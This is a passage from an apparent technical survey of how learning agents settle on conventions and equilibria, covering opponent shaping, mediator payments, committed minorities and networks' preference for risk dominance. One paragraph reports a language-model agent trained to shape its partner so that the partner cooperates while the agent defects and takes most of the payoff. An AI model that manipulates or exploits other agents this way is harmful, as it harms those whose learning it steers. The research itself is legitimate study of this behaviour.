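| Off-belief learning, designed to avoid arbitrary conventions | 23.77 | 23.89 |

Other-Play agents improved, which suggests that they had not fully learned the colour symmetry. But even after averaging, they scored more than seven points lower in cross-play than in self-play. SAD agents remained almost completely incompatible. Some conventions are the same for every colour. One of Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents used a hint about any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Swapping colours leaves that code unchanged, but a partner from another run may not know it. High-entropy training, described earlier, used no list of symmetries and achieved better two-player cross-play than any method in this table.

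### Choosing between several symmetric solutions

Other-Play can have several best policies that don't work together. In the two-round lever game, for example, one plan is to repeat the same lever after a match and another is to switch. Treutlein and colleagues explain that each relabelling lasts for a whole episode, so the two plans score equally well under every relabelling. They suggest that such ties, as well as imperfect training, may explain part of the gap between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi.

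Their remedy is a tie-breaking rule that all developers agree on in advance. Each developer trains several policies with Other-Play and keeps the one with the highest tie-breaking value. This value is the average of the numbers that a fixed, randomly initialised network assigns to the histories of play the policy produces. The method first renumbers the actions and observations in order of appearance, so the developers need not use the same labels. When each developer chose from 32 policies, cross-play was close to the best possible in both lever games. Fewer policies can be enough when the classes of solution are equally common. With two such classes, a developer who trains four policies has a 1 in 16 chance of missing the preferred one.

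Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal when developers share an algorithm but not labels. They still find it unsatisfactory, because agreeing on a random network is an arbitrary convention, like agreeing to drive on the left. Preferring simple policies would be a more natural way to break ties, and might favour repeating a successful choice over switching. In their three-round game, however, every best Other-Play policy arbitrarily selects one agent to switch after a mismatch. It would be more sensible for two strangers to both choose again at random, but Other-Play never learns this because it scores lower in training.

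*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) instead widens the set of relabellings to include any that turns the best slightly random policies into equally good ones, even if it changes how the game unfolds. Suppose matching on A gives a reward of 1 immediately and matching on B gives the same reward a step later. The wider set includes swapping A and B. Ordinary Other-Play doesn't use this swap because it changes the timing of the reward, so Other-Play can settle on either action.

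Agents trained with the wider set coordinated better with separately trained partners than agents that used only the game's own symmetries. The method learns the relabellings from trained policies, so developers don't have to list them. It can't improve the average cross-play payoff in the A and B game, where agents that treat the actions alike still match only half the time. But if matching on a third action gave a payoff of 0.9, the best policy under the wider set would be to choose that action, and separate runs that found it would match every time.

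## Opponent-aware and modified gradient updates

A developer can also change the direction of each gradient step without changing the rewards or the networks. Opponent-aware learners choose steps that influence what their partner learns next. Metric-based updates reshape the gradient so that an unwanted equilibrium repels the agents instead of attracting them.

### Differentiating through the partner's next step

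An independent learner improves its own return V₁(θ₁, θ₂) as if its partner's parameters θ₂ were fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, known as LOLA, in which the agent improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead. Here Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂ is the ordinary gradient step that the agent expects its partner to take, and η is the size of that step. Because the step depends on θ₁, the agent can differentiate through it, which gives the update direction

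∇₁V₁ + η × (∇₂V₁) × (∇₁∇₂V₂).

The added term multiplies how much the agent gains when its partner's policy changes by how much the agent can alter that change.

In the running stag hunt, let the agents hunt with probabilities x and y. The first agent's payoff rises by 4x per unit of y, and the partner's incentive to hunt, 4x − 3, rises by 4 per unit of x. Two LOLA agents therefore follow

x′ = 4y − 3 + 16ηx and y′ = 4x − 3 + 16ηy.

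The boundary between the basins moves from x + y = 1.5 to x + y = 1.5/(1 + 4η).

| Expected step η | Identical agents reach stag if they start above | Starts that reach stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary gradient) | 0.75 | 12.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 65% |

A single LOLA agent can be enough to bring the pair to stag. Suppose both agents start with a 0.5 probability of hunting stag and only the first uses LOLA, with η = 0.25. The first agent hunts more often while its partner hunts less. When the first agent's probability passes 0.75, the partner is still hunting almost 40% of the time. Hunting then becomes the better choice for the partner, and the pair reaches stag. From this starting point, one LOLA agent is enough if η is above about 0.21. If both agents use LOLA, the threshold is 0.125.

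This works only if the agent tries to influence its partner. If the agent predicts the partner's step and responds to it without differentiating through it, then x′ = 4y − 3 + 4η(4x − 3), and the boundary stays at 1.5.

In any generalised stag hunt, the term LOLA adds is never negative, because an agent never loses when its partner hunts more, and its own hunting always makes hunting more attractive to its partner. LOLA therefore pushes towards stag and needs no information about which equilibrium is better. In a common-payoff game with two actions, however, LOLA with a small η does not move the boundary. For example, if two drivers each start out equally likely to choose left or right, the added term is zero, so LOLA does not help them coordinate.

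### Reciprocity and its side effects

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where agents can respond to the previous round. Mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 runs, ordinary learners averaged −1.98 and LOLA agents −1.06. The agents played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, in 81% of the LOLA runs and 21% of the ordinary runs.

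The added term can also move agents away from an equilibrium. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem and apply forces x and y to the pedals. Their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, so every point with x + y = 1 is an equilibrium. Each LOLA rider pushes harder, expecting the other to give way. With a step size of 0.1, the total force settles at 1.33. If the riders push equally, each one's loss rises from 0 at equilibrium to 0.44.

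*COLA* (2022) attributes the problem to an inconsistency in LOLA. Each agent assumes that its partner is an ordinary gradient learner, which is false when both use LOLA. Letcher and colleagues' remedy shrinks LOLA's added term as the ordinary gradient approaches zero. They proved that it converges locally to stable equilibria, and it still learned tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

### Own learning and peer learning

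LOLA looks one step ahead and considers only the partner's learning. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Meta-MAPG, which looks several updates ahead and differentiates through everyone's learning. Its gradient has three parts:

- The ordinary policy gradient improves the agent's current policy.
- The own-learning term accounts for how the current policy affects the agent's own later updates.
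- The peer-learning term accounts for how it affects the partners' later updates, as in LOLA.

In the running stag hunt with plain gradient ascent, the own-learning term adds nothing, because the agent's slope, 4y − 3, doesn't depend on x. The entire correction to the plain gradient comes from the peer-learning term.

Kim and colleagues designed the method to adapt quickly to a partner that is still learning. The peer-learning term helped in the iterated prisoner's dilemma but made little difference when two agents controlled the front and back legs of one simulated robot and shared its reward. They explain that a partner with the same reward is already trying to learn the behavior the agent wants. The robot result is consistent with the unchanged boundary in common-payoff games.

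### Basin entry

In May 2026, Shcherbinin and colleagues reinterpreted Meta-MAPG as a way to select an equilibrium. They measure basin-entry probability, the chance that the policies are within the certified region of a chosen equilibrium after a fixed number of updates. The certified region is a ball around the equilibrium from which ordinary policy gradient provably converges to it, and it may be much smaller than the full basin. The choice of equilibrium only determines which runs count as successes and doesn't affect the updates.

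Let v be the ordinary gradient, M the Meta-MAPG correction and λ its strength, so that the update follows v + λM. Suppose that near the equilibrium the ordinary gradient pulls the policies back at a rate of at least μ per unit of distance. The analysis then asks whether M adds to this pull. It takes the matrix of M's derivatives at the equilibrium, averages it with its transpose and calls the negative of the largest eigenvalue μ_M. The alignment condition is μ_M > 0. If it holds and λ is small, the radius of the certified region grows from

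μ/(2L) to (μ + λμ_M)/(2L),

where L limits how quickly the slope of the update can change.

The larger region is centred on a slightly different point. The own-learning term vanishes at an equilibrium but the peer-learning term generally doesn't, so the update's fixed point is shifted from the original equilibrium by a distance roughly proportional to λ. The tandem riders' total force of 1.33 instead of 1 is an example.

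Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore fade the correction out once the policies have entered the region. If the policies stay there and the sum of step size times λ over the remaining updates is finite, those updates converge to the original equilibrium. Setting λ to zero is the simplest way to meet the second condition. The correction can also end too early. In the running game, two agents that have climbed from 0.55 to 0.65 with η = 0.1 would fall back to hare if it stopped there.

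The alignment condition is sufficient for the proof, but a correction can help even when the condition fails. In the running game, the correction, 16ηx, pushes towards stag everywhere, yet μ_M is negative because the push grows as x rises. The correction also doesn't move the pure equilibria, which are corners of the square.

### Results in small games and with neural networks

This work includes the grid experiment mentioned earlier, in which the share of starting policies that reached stag rose from 27.0% to 42.6%. It also runs each part of the update on its own from the same 100 random starts.

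| Update | Reached stag in the stag hunt | Cooperated in the iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term | 42% | 32% |
| With both terms | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning term accounts for all of the gain in the stag hunt and most of it in the prisoner's dilemma, where the difference between 32% and 37% is within sampling error. On the stag hunt grid, 72 starting points switched from hare to stag and none switched the other way. Ordinary policy gradient with steps of matching size reached stag from only 27.2% of starts, so larger steps don't explain the result. Raising λ from 0 to 5 steadily increased the share of starts that reached stag from 29.8% to 62.8%.

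Shcherbinin and colleagues checked whether the first correction pointed towards joint stag and found an average cosine of 0.83, where 1 would be exact agreement. This supports the idea that the correction steers agents towards stag, but they didn't measure μ_M or test the alignment condition.

Fading the correction made no measurable difference in the stag hunt. Over 80 seeds, 42.5% of runs reached stag with a fading correction, 41.25% with a constant one, and 31.25% with ordinary policy gradient.

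The results with neural networks were much weaker. The hardest test was an Overcooked kitchen where a counter separates the cooks, so neither can make soup alone. Each version was run with 25 seeds.

| Version | Mean return | Median | Best seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary independent PPO | 3.10 | 0 | 34.5 |
| Own-learning term | 0.06 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Peer-learning term | 4.77 | 0 | 117 |
| Both terms | 2.71 | 0 | 33 |
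| Both terms, switched off halfway | 0.21 | 0 | 2.25 |

The runs with the peer-learning term had the best mean because of one seed, and the other 24 average 0.09. Switching the correction off halfway failed in all 25 runs, probably because the agents hadn't entered a good basin by then. The networks used a rough approximation of the correction, limited to the size of the ordinary gradient, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a better version would work. Three other cooperative tasks showed no clear differences, and agents defected under every version in a prisoner's dilemma. So far, the evidence that Meta-MAPG selects better equilibria comes from games small enough to solve by hand.

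### Making hare unstable

In *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (October 2026), Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues multiply the agents' combined gradient by a matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others. The matrix is the inverse of a metric, a rule for measuring distance between policies. The matrix can't move an equilibrium where every agent's gradient is zero, because any matrix times zero is zero, but it can change whether nearby policies approach that equilibrium or leave it.

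This is possible if the ordinary update pushes the agents slightly away from hare in some direction. Hare still attracts them if the rest of the update turns them back before they get far. Scaling up the update enough in that direction makes the outward push outweigh the turning back.

The method uses one matrix at the stag equilibrium to keep it a sink, which attracts nearby policies from every direction. It uses another at the hare equilibrium to make it a source, which repels nearby policies in every direction. Between the two equilibria, it blends the matrices according to the distance from each. A single fixed matrix wouldn't work in the paper's stag hunt, because any matrix that made hare unstable would also make stag unstable.

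In that game, each agent chooses a degree of commitment to the stag. With full commitments, joint hunting is worth 3, hare 1.6 and hunting alone 0, which gives a threshold of 0.53. A penalty on strong commitments moves the equilibria to (0.89, 0.64) for stag and (0.03, 0.34) for hare. On a 9 × 9 grid of starting points, plain gradient play reached the stag equilibrium from 36 and the hare equilibrium from 45. With the metric, all 81 reached stag. The theory covers only behaviour close to each equilibrium, so the result for the whole grid is experimental. The experiment used exact gradients.

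The result depends on the design of the game, in which one agent's payoffs count about 67 times as much as the other's, relative to the cost of commitment. If the stakes were equal, each agent's commitment would affect the other's incentive by the same amount, and the theory implies that no metric could make hare unstable. This limit applies to a version of the running stag hunt with the same smooth costs for both agents. It also applies to common-payoff games, including the two drivers, although a metric can still change the size of the basins in those games.

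When the method applies, it can determine which of two mirror-image equilibria the players reach. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma with two equilibria that differed only in which player earned more, gradient play reached each one in 60 of 120 runs, while the metric sent all 120 runs to the chosen one. Mahesh and colleagues proved that no update rule that treats the players alike can make one such equilibrium attracting and the other not, so the designer has to specify which one to favor.

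### What each method has to know

| Method | Knowledge of the partners | Knowledge of the equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Parameters or a fitted model, payoffs and learning rule | None |
| Meta-MAPG with fading | As for LOLA, over several updates | A sign that the agents have entered the right basin |
| Metric-based update | Everyone's gradients, and how they change near both equilibria | The location of both equilibria |

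A developer who trains all the agents together has their parameters and learning rules, but could also simply make them share rewards. Opponent-aware learning would be most useful with partners from other developers, whose parameters and learning rules are usually private. An agent can instead fit a model to a partner's observed actions, but the results are worse. Foerster and colleagues tested both approaches in a game where taking a coin of the partner's colour hurts the partner. Their agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time with access to the partner's parameters and 60% with a fitted model. Many different network weights produce the same behaviour, so an agent can't recover its partner's true weights from actions alone.

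Newer methods need less information. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained a small language model to influence another one, using only a record of both players' actions. The influencing agent updated its policy after every five episodes and its partner after each one, so the influencing agent could learn from the partner's changes without derivatives. In an iterated stag hunt, nine of ten ordinary pairs settled on hare, while all five runs with one influencing agent reached stag. The method also taught partners to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma while the influencing agent defected. The influencing agent earned 3.96 per round and its partner earned 0.10, which is less than the 1 the partner would have earned from mutual defection.

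Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to produce an agent's learning updates from its own payoffs and the play it observes. In a repeated stag hunt with a payoff of 4 for joint hunting, a rule learned on the prisoner's dilemma averaged 3.42 with a range of partners, compared with 3.34 for an ordinary learner. LOLA with a fitted model averaged 3.55, but it also used the partner's payoffs and assumed the partner was an ordinary gradient learner. In the coin game, which has too many situations to adjust one by one, the learned rule turned into ordinary policy gradient.

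The number of players is another obstacle, because an opponent-aware agent must anticipate every partner's learning. Kim and colleagues found that performance in rock-paper-scissors fell as they went from two players to four. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a more scalable method, Advantage Alignment, which favours actions that benefit partners when the agent's own past actions have turned out well. The method avoids second derivatives but still needs estimates of the partners' advantages. Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce Advantage Alignment's prisoner's dilemma result in any of six runs.

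The metric-based method is even harder to scale, because its matrix has 100 million entries for policies with 10,000 parameters in total. Mahesh and colleagues proved that rescaling each agent's gradient separately can't make hare unstable in the two-agent stag hunt, so each agent's step must also depend on its partner's gradient. A designer who already knows the parameters of the stag equilibrium could instead start the agents there. The method makes more sense where the designer wants agents to settle into a known convention from any starting point, and Mahesh and colleagues plan to apply it to give-way rules for cars and ships.

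## Moving agents out of an inefficient equilibrium

Most of the methods described so far act while the agents are still learning. But a developer may have agents that have already settled on hare, and ordinary training gives them little incentive to switch.

### Why settled agents stay put

Suppose two agents in the running stag hunt example each hunt only once in 1,000 rounds. An agent that hunts alone gives up a payoff of 3 and learns almost nothing about joint hunting. In 10,000 rounds each agent hunts about ten times, but there is only a 1% chance that they ever hunt in the same round, so they will probably keep seeing a payoff of 0 from hunting. A Q-learner that has stopped exploring never hunts, so its estimate for hunting stays the same no matter what its partner does.

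Softmax policies learn slowly when they are nearly certain of an action, as described earlier, and this adds to the problem. If the partner suddenly starts hunting in every round, an agent that hunts 1% of the time learns about 640 times more slowly under softmax policy gradient than one that hunts half the time. An agent that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%, compared with only 1.5 times as long under replicator dynamics.

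Raising the exploration temperature gives the agents new data, but in this game they return to hare when it falls.

### A temporary subsidy

Suppose an outsider pays an agent s each time it hunts. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting yields 4p + s on average and taking hare yields 3, so the subsidy must exceed 3 − 4p to make hunting the better choice. This threshold is 3 when the partner always takes hare and 1 when the partner hunts half the time. The subsidy can stop once each agent expects the other to hunt with probability above 0.75.

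The table shows what this costs if both agents follow replicator dynamics and start by hunting 1% of the time. In each round, an agent's log-odds of hunting change by 0.01 times the payoff advantage of hunting.

| Subsidy per hunt | Rounds until both hunt 75% of the time | Total paid to each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | about 1,330 | about 340 |
| 4 | about 350 | about 220 |
| 10 | about 70 | about 160 |

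The larger subsidy costs less in total because it ends sooner. It should continue a little past 75%, since a few unlucky rounds at the threshold could send the agents back to choosing hare.

Subsidising only one agent costs more than subsidising both. With a subsidy of 4, subsidising one takes about 2,400 rounds and costs 7,800, while subsidising both costs 440. While the subsidised agent is still learning to hunt stag, its partner's policy shifts further towards hare and then takes a long time to change.

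The outsider could also pay an agent only when it hunts stag alone. If that payment exceeds 3, hunting stag is better than hunting hare whatever the partner does, and the payments stop once both agents hunt stag.

### Steering learners with payments

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) developed a general version of this idea in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*. A mediator watches agents play a game for T rounds and tries to steer them to a chosen pure equilibrium. It knows the game, whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and can pay the agents but not fine them. It doesn't know how the agents learn, only that each one's regret stays below a bound R(T) that grows more slowly than T. Such agents are called no-regret learners because their average regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows.

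The mediator aims to make the average payment per round shrink to zero and the outcomes of play approach those of the target equilibrium.

A fixed total budget can't achieve this for every no-regret learner. The proof uses a coordination game and learners that play the poor equilibrium as long as it remains an equilibrium under the mediator's payments. Otherwise, they respond in a way that collects more than one half from the mediator. With a total budget of B, this can happen at most 2B times, which adds too little regret to violate the no-regret bound. The learners therefore play the poor equilibrium in all but a limited number of rounds. Some learners can be much easier to move. A total of 440 was enough for the replicator pair above.

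For one-shot games, the payment rule is:

- an agent that doesn't play its part of the target equilibrium gets nothing;
- an agent that does gets α if everyone else does too;
- it gets 1 + α if anyone else does not.

In the running game's units, this makes hunting worth 4 + 4α whatever the partner does, while hare is worth 3. In general, playing the target always earns at least α more than any alternative. Each deviation therefore adds at least α to an agent's regret, and the bound on regret limits how often agents can deviate. A larger α reduces deviations but costs more when everyone complies. Zhang and colleagues balance the two by setting

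α = √ε, where ε = 4nR(T)/T

and n is the number of agents. Once T is large enough for α to be at most 1, the average payment and the distance from the target outcome are both at most 2√ε.

If regret grows like √T, this bound shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. For two agents with R(T) = √T, it allows an average payment of about 0.7 per round in the running game after a million rounds. The mediator can lower the bound to about 0.03 in that game by setting α to 0 and compensating only lone hunters, because an agent whose partner hunts already gets 1 more from hunting than from taking hare.

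The same rule can move drivers from driving on the left to driving on the right, since the target equilibrium doesn't have to give them higher payoffs. Steering agents to a mixed equilibrium is harder. Zhang and colleagues give a game in which payments alone can't do this, and show that private recommendations to each agent solve the problem.

### Sequential games

In a game with several steps, a strategy includes choices for situations that may never arise. If the mediator can see the agents' full strategies, it can compensate each agent for the other agents' deviations, and it can still steer them with a constant limit on payments per round. If it sees only the moves that agents actually make, any constant limit is too low in some games.

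The counterexample is a stag hunt with n players. In most rounds, one random player acts alone and gets 1/2 for hare or 0 for stag. In the other rounds, on average one in n + 1, the players act in turn. Each gets 1 if all choose stag, but as soon as one chooses hare, the round ends and everyone gets 0. A player can't tell which kind of round it is in.

Suppose everyone currently takes hare. The mediator could pay players for choosing stag when they act alone, but they also do this in the good equilibrium, so the payments would never end. Its only other option is to pay a player that starts a group hunt when the next player breaks it off. This happens 1/n as often, so the payment must exceed roughly n/2 to change the player's choice. With any fixed limit on the payment, steering is therefore impossible in a large enough group.

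Letting the limit grow like T^(1/8), where T is the number of rounds, solves the problem. The mediator pays a small bonus when every agent follows the target and a large sum to agents who follow it when another agent doesn't. The average payment then shrinks only like T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

These are worst-case rates. In experiments on four benchmark games, including three-player poker, a maximum payment of 8 or less was usually enough to bring a standard no-regret algorithm exactly to the target. However, the payments began after only ten rounds, before the agents had settled into any equilibrium.

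### Unknown payoffs and learning rules

A mediator that doesn't know the payoffs can learn them through payments. In the running game, it could pay one agent enough to keep taking hare and offer the other various amounts for hunting. The second agent would mostly take hare when offered less than 3 and mostly hunt when offered more, which reveals how much it gives up by hunting alone. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) combines such tests with steering. Its mediator observes only the agents' moves, yet it finds the best equilibrium it can recommend while steering agents towards it. Zhang and colleagues had left this as an open problem. Average payments again shrink roughly like T^(−1/8).

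The mediator labels each round, and the method makes the strong assumption that agents keep a separate learning state for each label, with a fresh one for every new label. Each test therefore involves a learner with no history, whereas a network that has settled on hare would start the test with what it learned in earlier rounds.

In 20 runs of a stag hunt with a threshold of 0.67, agents soon followed the mediator's recommendations. These were nearly random at first, so play moved towards an even mix of stag and hare before it reached joint stag.

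Other methods assume that the mediator knows the payoffs but not the learning rule. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) gives the mediator a list of possible rules, and the mediator trains a payment strategy on simulations of them. The method assumes that the agents' next policies depend only on their current policies and rewards.

A wrong guess about the rule can make steering fail or raise its cost. In a stag hunt where the agents' average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0, a strategy designed for the faster agents reached its target with the slower ones in only 13% of trials. The strategy designed for the slower agents succeeded with them in 99% of trials. It also worked on the faster agents, but at a cost of 8.2, compared with 5.6 for the strategy designed for them. A strategy that updated its guess during steering succeeded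 in 87% of trials with slow agents and 99% with fast ones.

Huang and colleagues also simulated agents that slow their learning when payments are high to prolong the payments. Unlike the replicator pair, such agents can end up further from the target when subsidies are large. The method did work with convolutional networks in a small grid version of the stag hunt. The agents learned to hunt stag with steering and to take hares without it, although the mediator saw only their recent play. Huang and colleagues evaluated the final policies under steering, so the tests don't establish whether the agents would have kept hunting stag without payments.

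Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, fit a model of the learners to a few observations, so they need no list of rules. The model must keep probabilities valid and move agents towards higher payoffs. They then recalculate the payments as new observations arrive, an approach related to adaptive mechanism design. They tested this method on the running game with a lone hunter's payoff raised to 1. From 100 starting points, the agents ended almost exactly at joint stag, with an average control cost of 50. Two other ways of fitting the model failed on average, with control costs of over 1,000.

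The payments in that test could not exceed 2, which raises a lone stag hunter's payoff only to 3, the same as the payoff for choosing hare. Two agents that hunt stag once in 1,000 rounds would therefore gain at most 0.003 per round on average from hunting it, and would take a very long time to move away from hare.

For very large populations, *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) studies steering when the mediator doesn't know the game's dynamics.

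### Committed partners

A developer who can't give the agents extra reward may be able to control one of their partners. If that partner is scripted to always hunt stag, the learner earns 1 more per round from stag than from hare, but the scripted partner loses 3 per round until the learner switches to stag. If the developer then replaces the scripted partner with an agent that takes hare, the learner will go back to hare. Training each agent separately with a scripted stag hunter and pairing them afterwards avoids this, because both agents then start out hunting stag often enough to make stag the better choice.

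Scripting the partner requires knowing only that stag is the best reply to stag. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies the more general problem of steering learners through one's own play. According to Yorulmaz and Başar, it includes impossibility results and identifies what the steering player must know.

The share of committed agents needed to move a population depends on how much the other agents remember. Suppose agents in a large population meet at random and choose the best reply to their last five partners. In the running game, an agent hunts if at least four of those five hunted. Calculation shows that a population that takes hare switches to stag once about 40% of its members always hunt. If agents knew the exact share of hunters, 75% would have to be committed. Short memories help because some agents happen to meet several committed hunters, start hunting and influence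 others. For drivers choosing a side of the road, the corresponding figures are 17% and 50%. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) likewise finds in simulations that the required minority generally grows with memory length.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested committed minorities among language-model agents that earned points for choosing the same name as their partner. Once a population agreed on a name, it kept that name indefinitely. A large enough minority committed to another name converted everyone, while a smaller one left the population in a mixed state. The minority had to be larger when the established name was one the model tended to favour.

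According to Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, the share of committed agents needed to move a population out of an equilibrium is about 25% in human groups and between 2% and 67% in language-model populations, depending on the model. They also simulated 10,000 agents using policies extracted from four language models. On their most uneven network, the median share needed was 3% when the committed agents had the most connections, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest.

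The names in these experiments have equal value, so the experiments resemble the drivers' choice more than the stag hunt. The calculation above suggests that moving a population from hare to stag would take more than twice as many committed agents.

### Restarts, resets and replacement

Restarting training helps only if the new starting policies can fall in the stag basin. Uniformly random starts succeed 16.1% of the time under replicator dynamics, so a developer would need 18 restarts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Networks that start near 0.5 would return to hare every time. Huang and colleagues also point out that restarting is often impossible for an outside mediator, who may have no power to reset the agents.

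Resetting only the final layer of each network can restore random choices while keeping much of what the network has learned about its environment. The reset doesn't lead to stag on its own, but it greatly reduces the total subsidy needed. If it returns both replicator agents to 0.5, a subsidy of 4 needs about 30 rounds and totals 78 per agent, compared with 350 rounds and 220 without the reset. Resetting only one agent achieves little, because its partner still takes hare and the reset agent soon learns to do the same.

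A developer can also replace some of the population with agents trained to hunt. If these agents continue to learn, they keep hunting only while more than 75% of their partners hunt. Replacing a group whose members mostly meet each other is therefore better than replacing the same number of scattered agents. If 80% of their meetings are within the group, hunting earns them 3.2 on average even when everyone outside takes hare. The group can keep hunting, but its neighbours may still meet too few hunters to switch.

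### Whether the new equilibrium lasts

| Method | What the designer must control | Main cost | What happens in the running game afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | The agents' rewards | Payments until both agents reliably hunt | Ordinary gradient learners keep hunting; the no-regret guarantee doesn't cover play after payments end |
| Committed partners | The scripted agents | Up to 3 per round for each lone hunter | Stag lasts if all the others have switched; a partial switch can reverse |
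| Restart | All agents | Repeated training | Stag lasts if a run reaches it |
| Reset with a subsidy | All agents' weights and rewards | Some retraining and smaller payments | Same as for payments |
| Replacement | The replaced agents | Training the new agents | Stag lasts where more than 75% of partners hunt |

Even a complete switch may be easy to undo. In the population whose members remember five partners, an agent chooses hare if two of those five did. Moving that population to stag takes about 40% of agents committed to stag, but moving it back takes only about 3% committed to hare.

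## Whether payoff dominance and risk dominance predict what networks do

Slow cooling in two-action games and log-linear learning both favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. Those results cover small games and idealised learners, so researchers have to test whether trained networks behave the same way. *Deep Learning Across Games* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2025) reports the largest test, which trained two networks on about a billion random games without repeating any.

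### Learning across a billion random games

Each network receives the full payoff table, including its partner's payoffs, and returns a probability for each of its actions. At every training step, the program draws 128 new games, both networks play them, and each adjusts its own weights. The program scales each player's payoffs to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On that scale, the payoffs in the running stag hunt example are 1 for hunting stag together, −1.67 for hunting stag alone and 0.33 for hunting hare.

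The networks minimise squared regret. Regret is the difference between what the best action would have earned against the partner's current probabilities and what the network earned. If both agents in the running game hunt stag half the time, each averages 2.5 when hare would have earned 3, so the regret is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The gradient of this loss points the same way as the ordinary payoff gradient, but its size also depends on the regret, so the networks change most in the games they play badly. Condorelli and Furlan squared the regret because training on payoffs directly did not converge.

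This loss doesn't favour either equilibrium. Two networks that always hunted stag in the running game would have zero regret, and so would two that always took hare. Any tendency toward one equilibrium must come from the path training takes.

After training, Condorelli and Furlan tested the networks on 131,072 new games of each size and matched their play to the nearest equilibrium.

| Games with several equilibria | Two actions | Three actions |
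|---|---|---|
| All: networks chose the risk-dominant equilibrium | 99% | 76% |
| Payoff-dominant and risk-dominant equilibria differ: networks chose the risk-dominant one | 97.6% | 65% |
| Payoff-dominant and risk-dominant equilibria differ: networks chose the payoff-dominant one | 1.5% | 29% |

In random two-action games that have a payoff-dominant equilibrium, that equilibrium is also risk-dominant about 71% of the time. A high overall score could therefore reflect either criterion, so the real test is the games where the two disagree. They disagreed in about 2,400 of the two-action test games, and in those games the networks almost always gave up the higher payoff.

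Risk dominance predicts the networks' choices less well in games with three actions. Its definition is also more complicated there, because it relies on a procedure by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in which players start with a guess about how each other will play and gradually replace it with how they actually play. Even when the payoff-dominant equilibrium was also risk-dominant, the networks chose a different one in 18% of three-action games.

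### How far the result depends on the set-up

Each network is given its partner's payoffs and, for computing its regret, its partner's exact probabilities. Independent learners usually have neither. Condorelli and Furlan also tested networks without the exact probabilities, and instead gave each one a single action sampled from its partner. In one version they also replaced squared regret with plain regret, which makes the gradient the same as in ordinary policy gradient.

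That version failed to learn games whose only equilibrium is mixed. But in games with at least one pure equilibrium, its strategies differed from the original ones by only 0.01 on average, where 1 means a completely different choice. About a seventh of those games have several equilibria, and the learned strategies can have switched from one pure equilibrium to another in at most about a tenth of that seventh. The preference for risk dominance therefore doesn't depend on squaring the regret.

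The networks do need to see their partner's payoffs. Without them, each network learns the action that does best against a partner choosing at random (hare, in the running game).

Changing the network width, batch size, learning-rate schedule or payoff distribution shifted the strategies by at most 0.03 on average, and changing the random seed also had little effect. The choice of training games mattered more. Networks trained on a quarter of all two-action games, chosen to include every type of strategic situation, differed from the originals by about 0.06 on the remaining games. When the quarter left out most games that have several equilibria or only a mixed equilibrium, the difference rose to 0.41 and the networks often played badly.

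Separate runs learn compatible strategies partly because the networks don't form arbitrary conventions. When two equilibria are tied on risk dominance, the networks randomise between their actions. In the game of opera and football, this earns each player 2/3 on average, less than the 1 a player would get if both always went to the other player's favourite event. The behaviour that makes runs compatible therefore lowers payoffs in games that need a convention.

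### Why learning across games favours risk dominance

A plausible explanation is that untrained networks choose each action about half the time, so in a symmetric two-action game the first updates favour the risk-dominant action. Each network's preference for that action then reinforces the other's. This fits the timing, because the networks did most of their learning about pure equilibria in the first 250,000 of the billion games.

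The same reasoning extends to many games where the players have different payoffs. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two players' thresholds for hunting. If their stakes are equal, gradient ascent leads to stag when the starting probabilities add up to more than p₁ + p₂. Two networks that start at 0.5 therefore reach stag if p₁ + p₂ is below 1, which is also when stag is risk-dominant.

A second argument doesn't need equal stakes. Suppose a selection rule has three properties:

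- It treats both players and both action labels alike.
- It depends only on the thresholds.
- It never abandons an equilibrium because that equilibrium's payoffs have risen.

Suppose such a rule chose hare in a game where p₁ + p₂ is below 1. If we swap the players and exchange the names of the actions, the rule must choose stag in the new game, which has thresholds 1 − p₂ and 1 − p₁. These are higher than p₁ and p₂, respectively. Raising the payoffs for joint stag can lower the thresholds to p₁ and p₂, and the rule must still choose stag. This contradicts the original choice of hare, so the rule must follow risk dominance.

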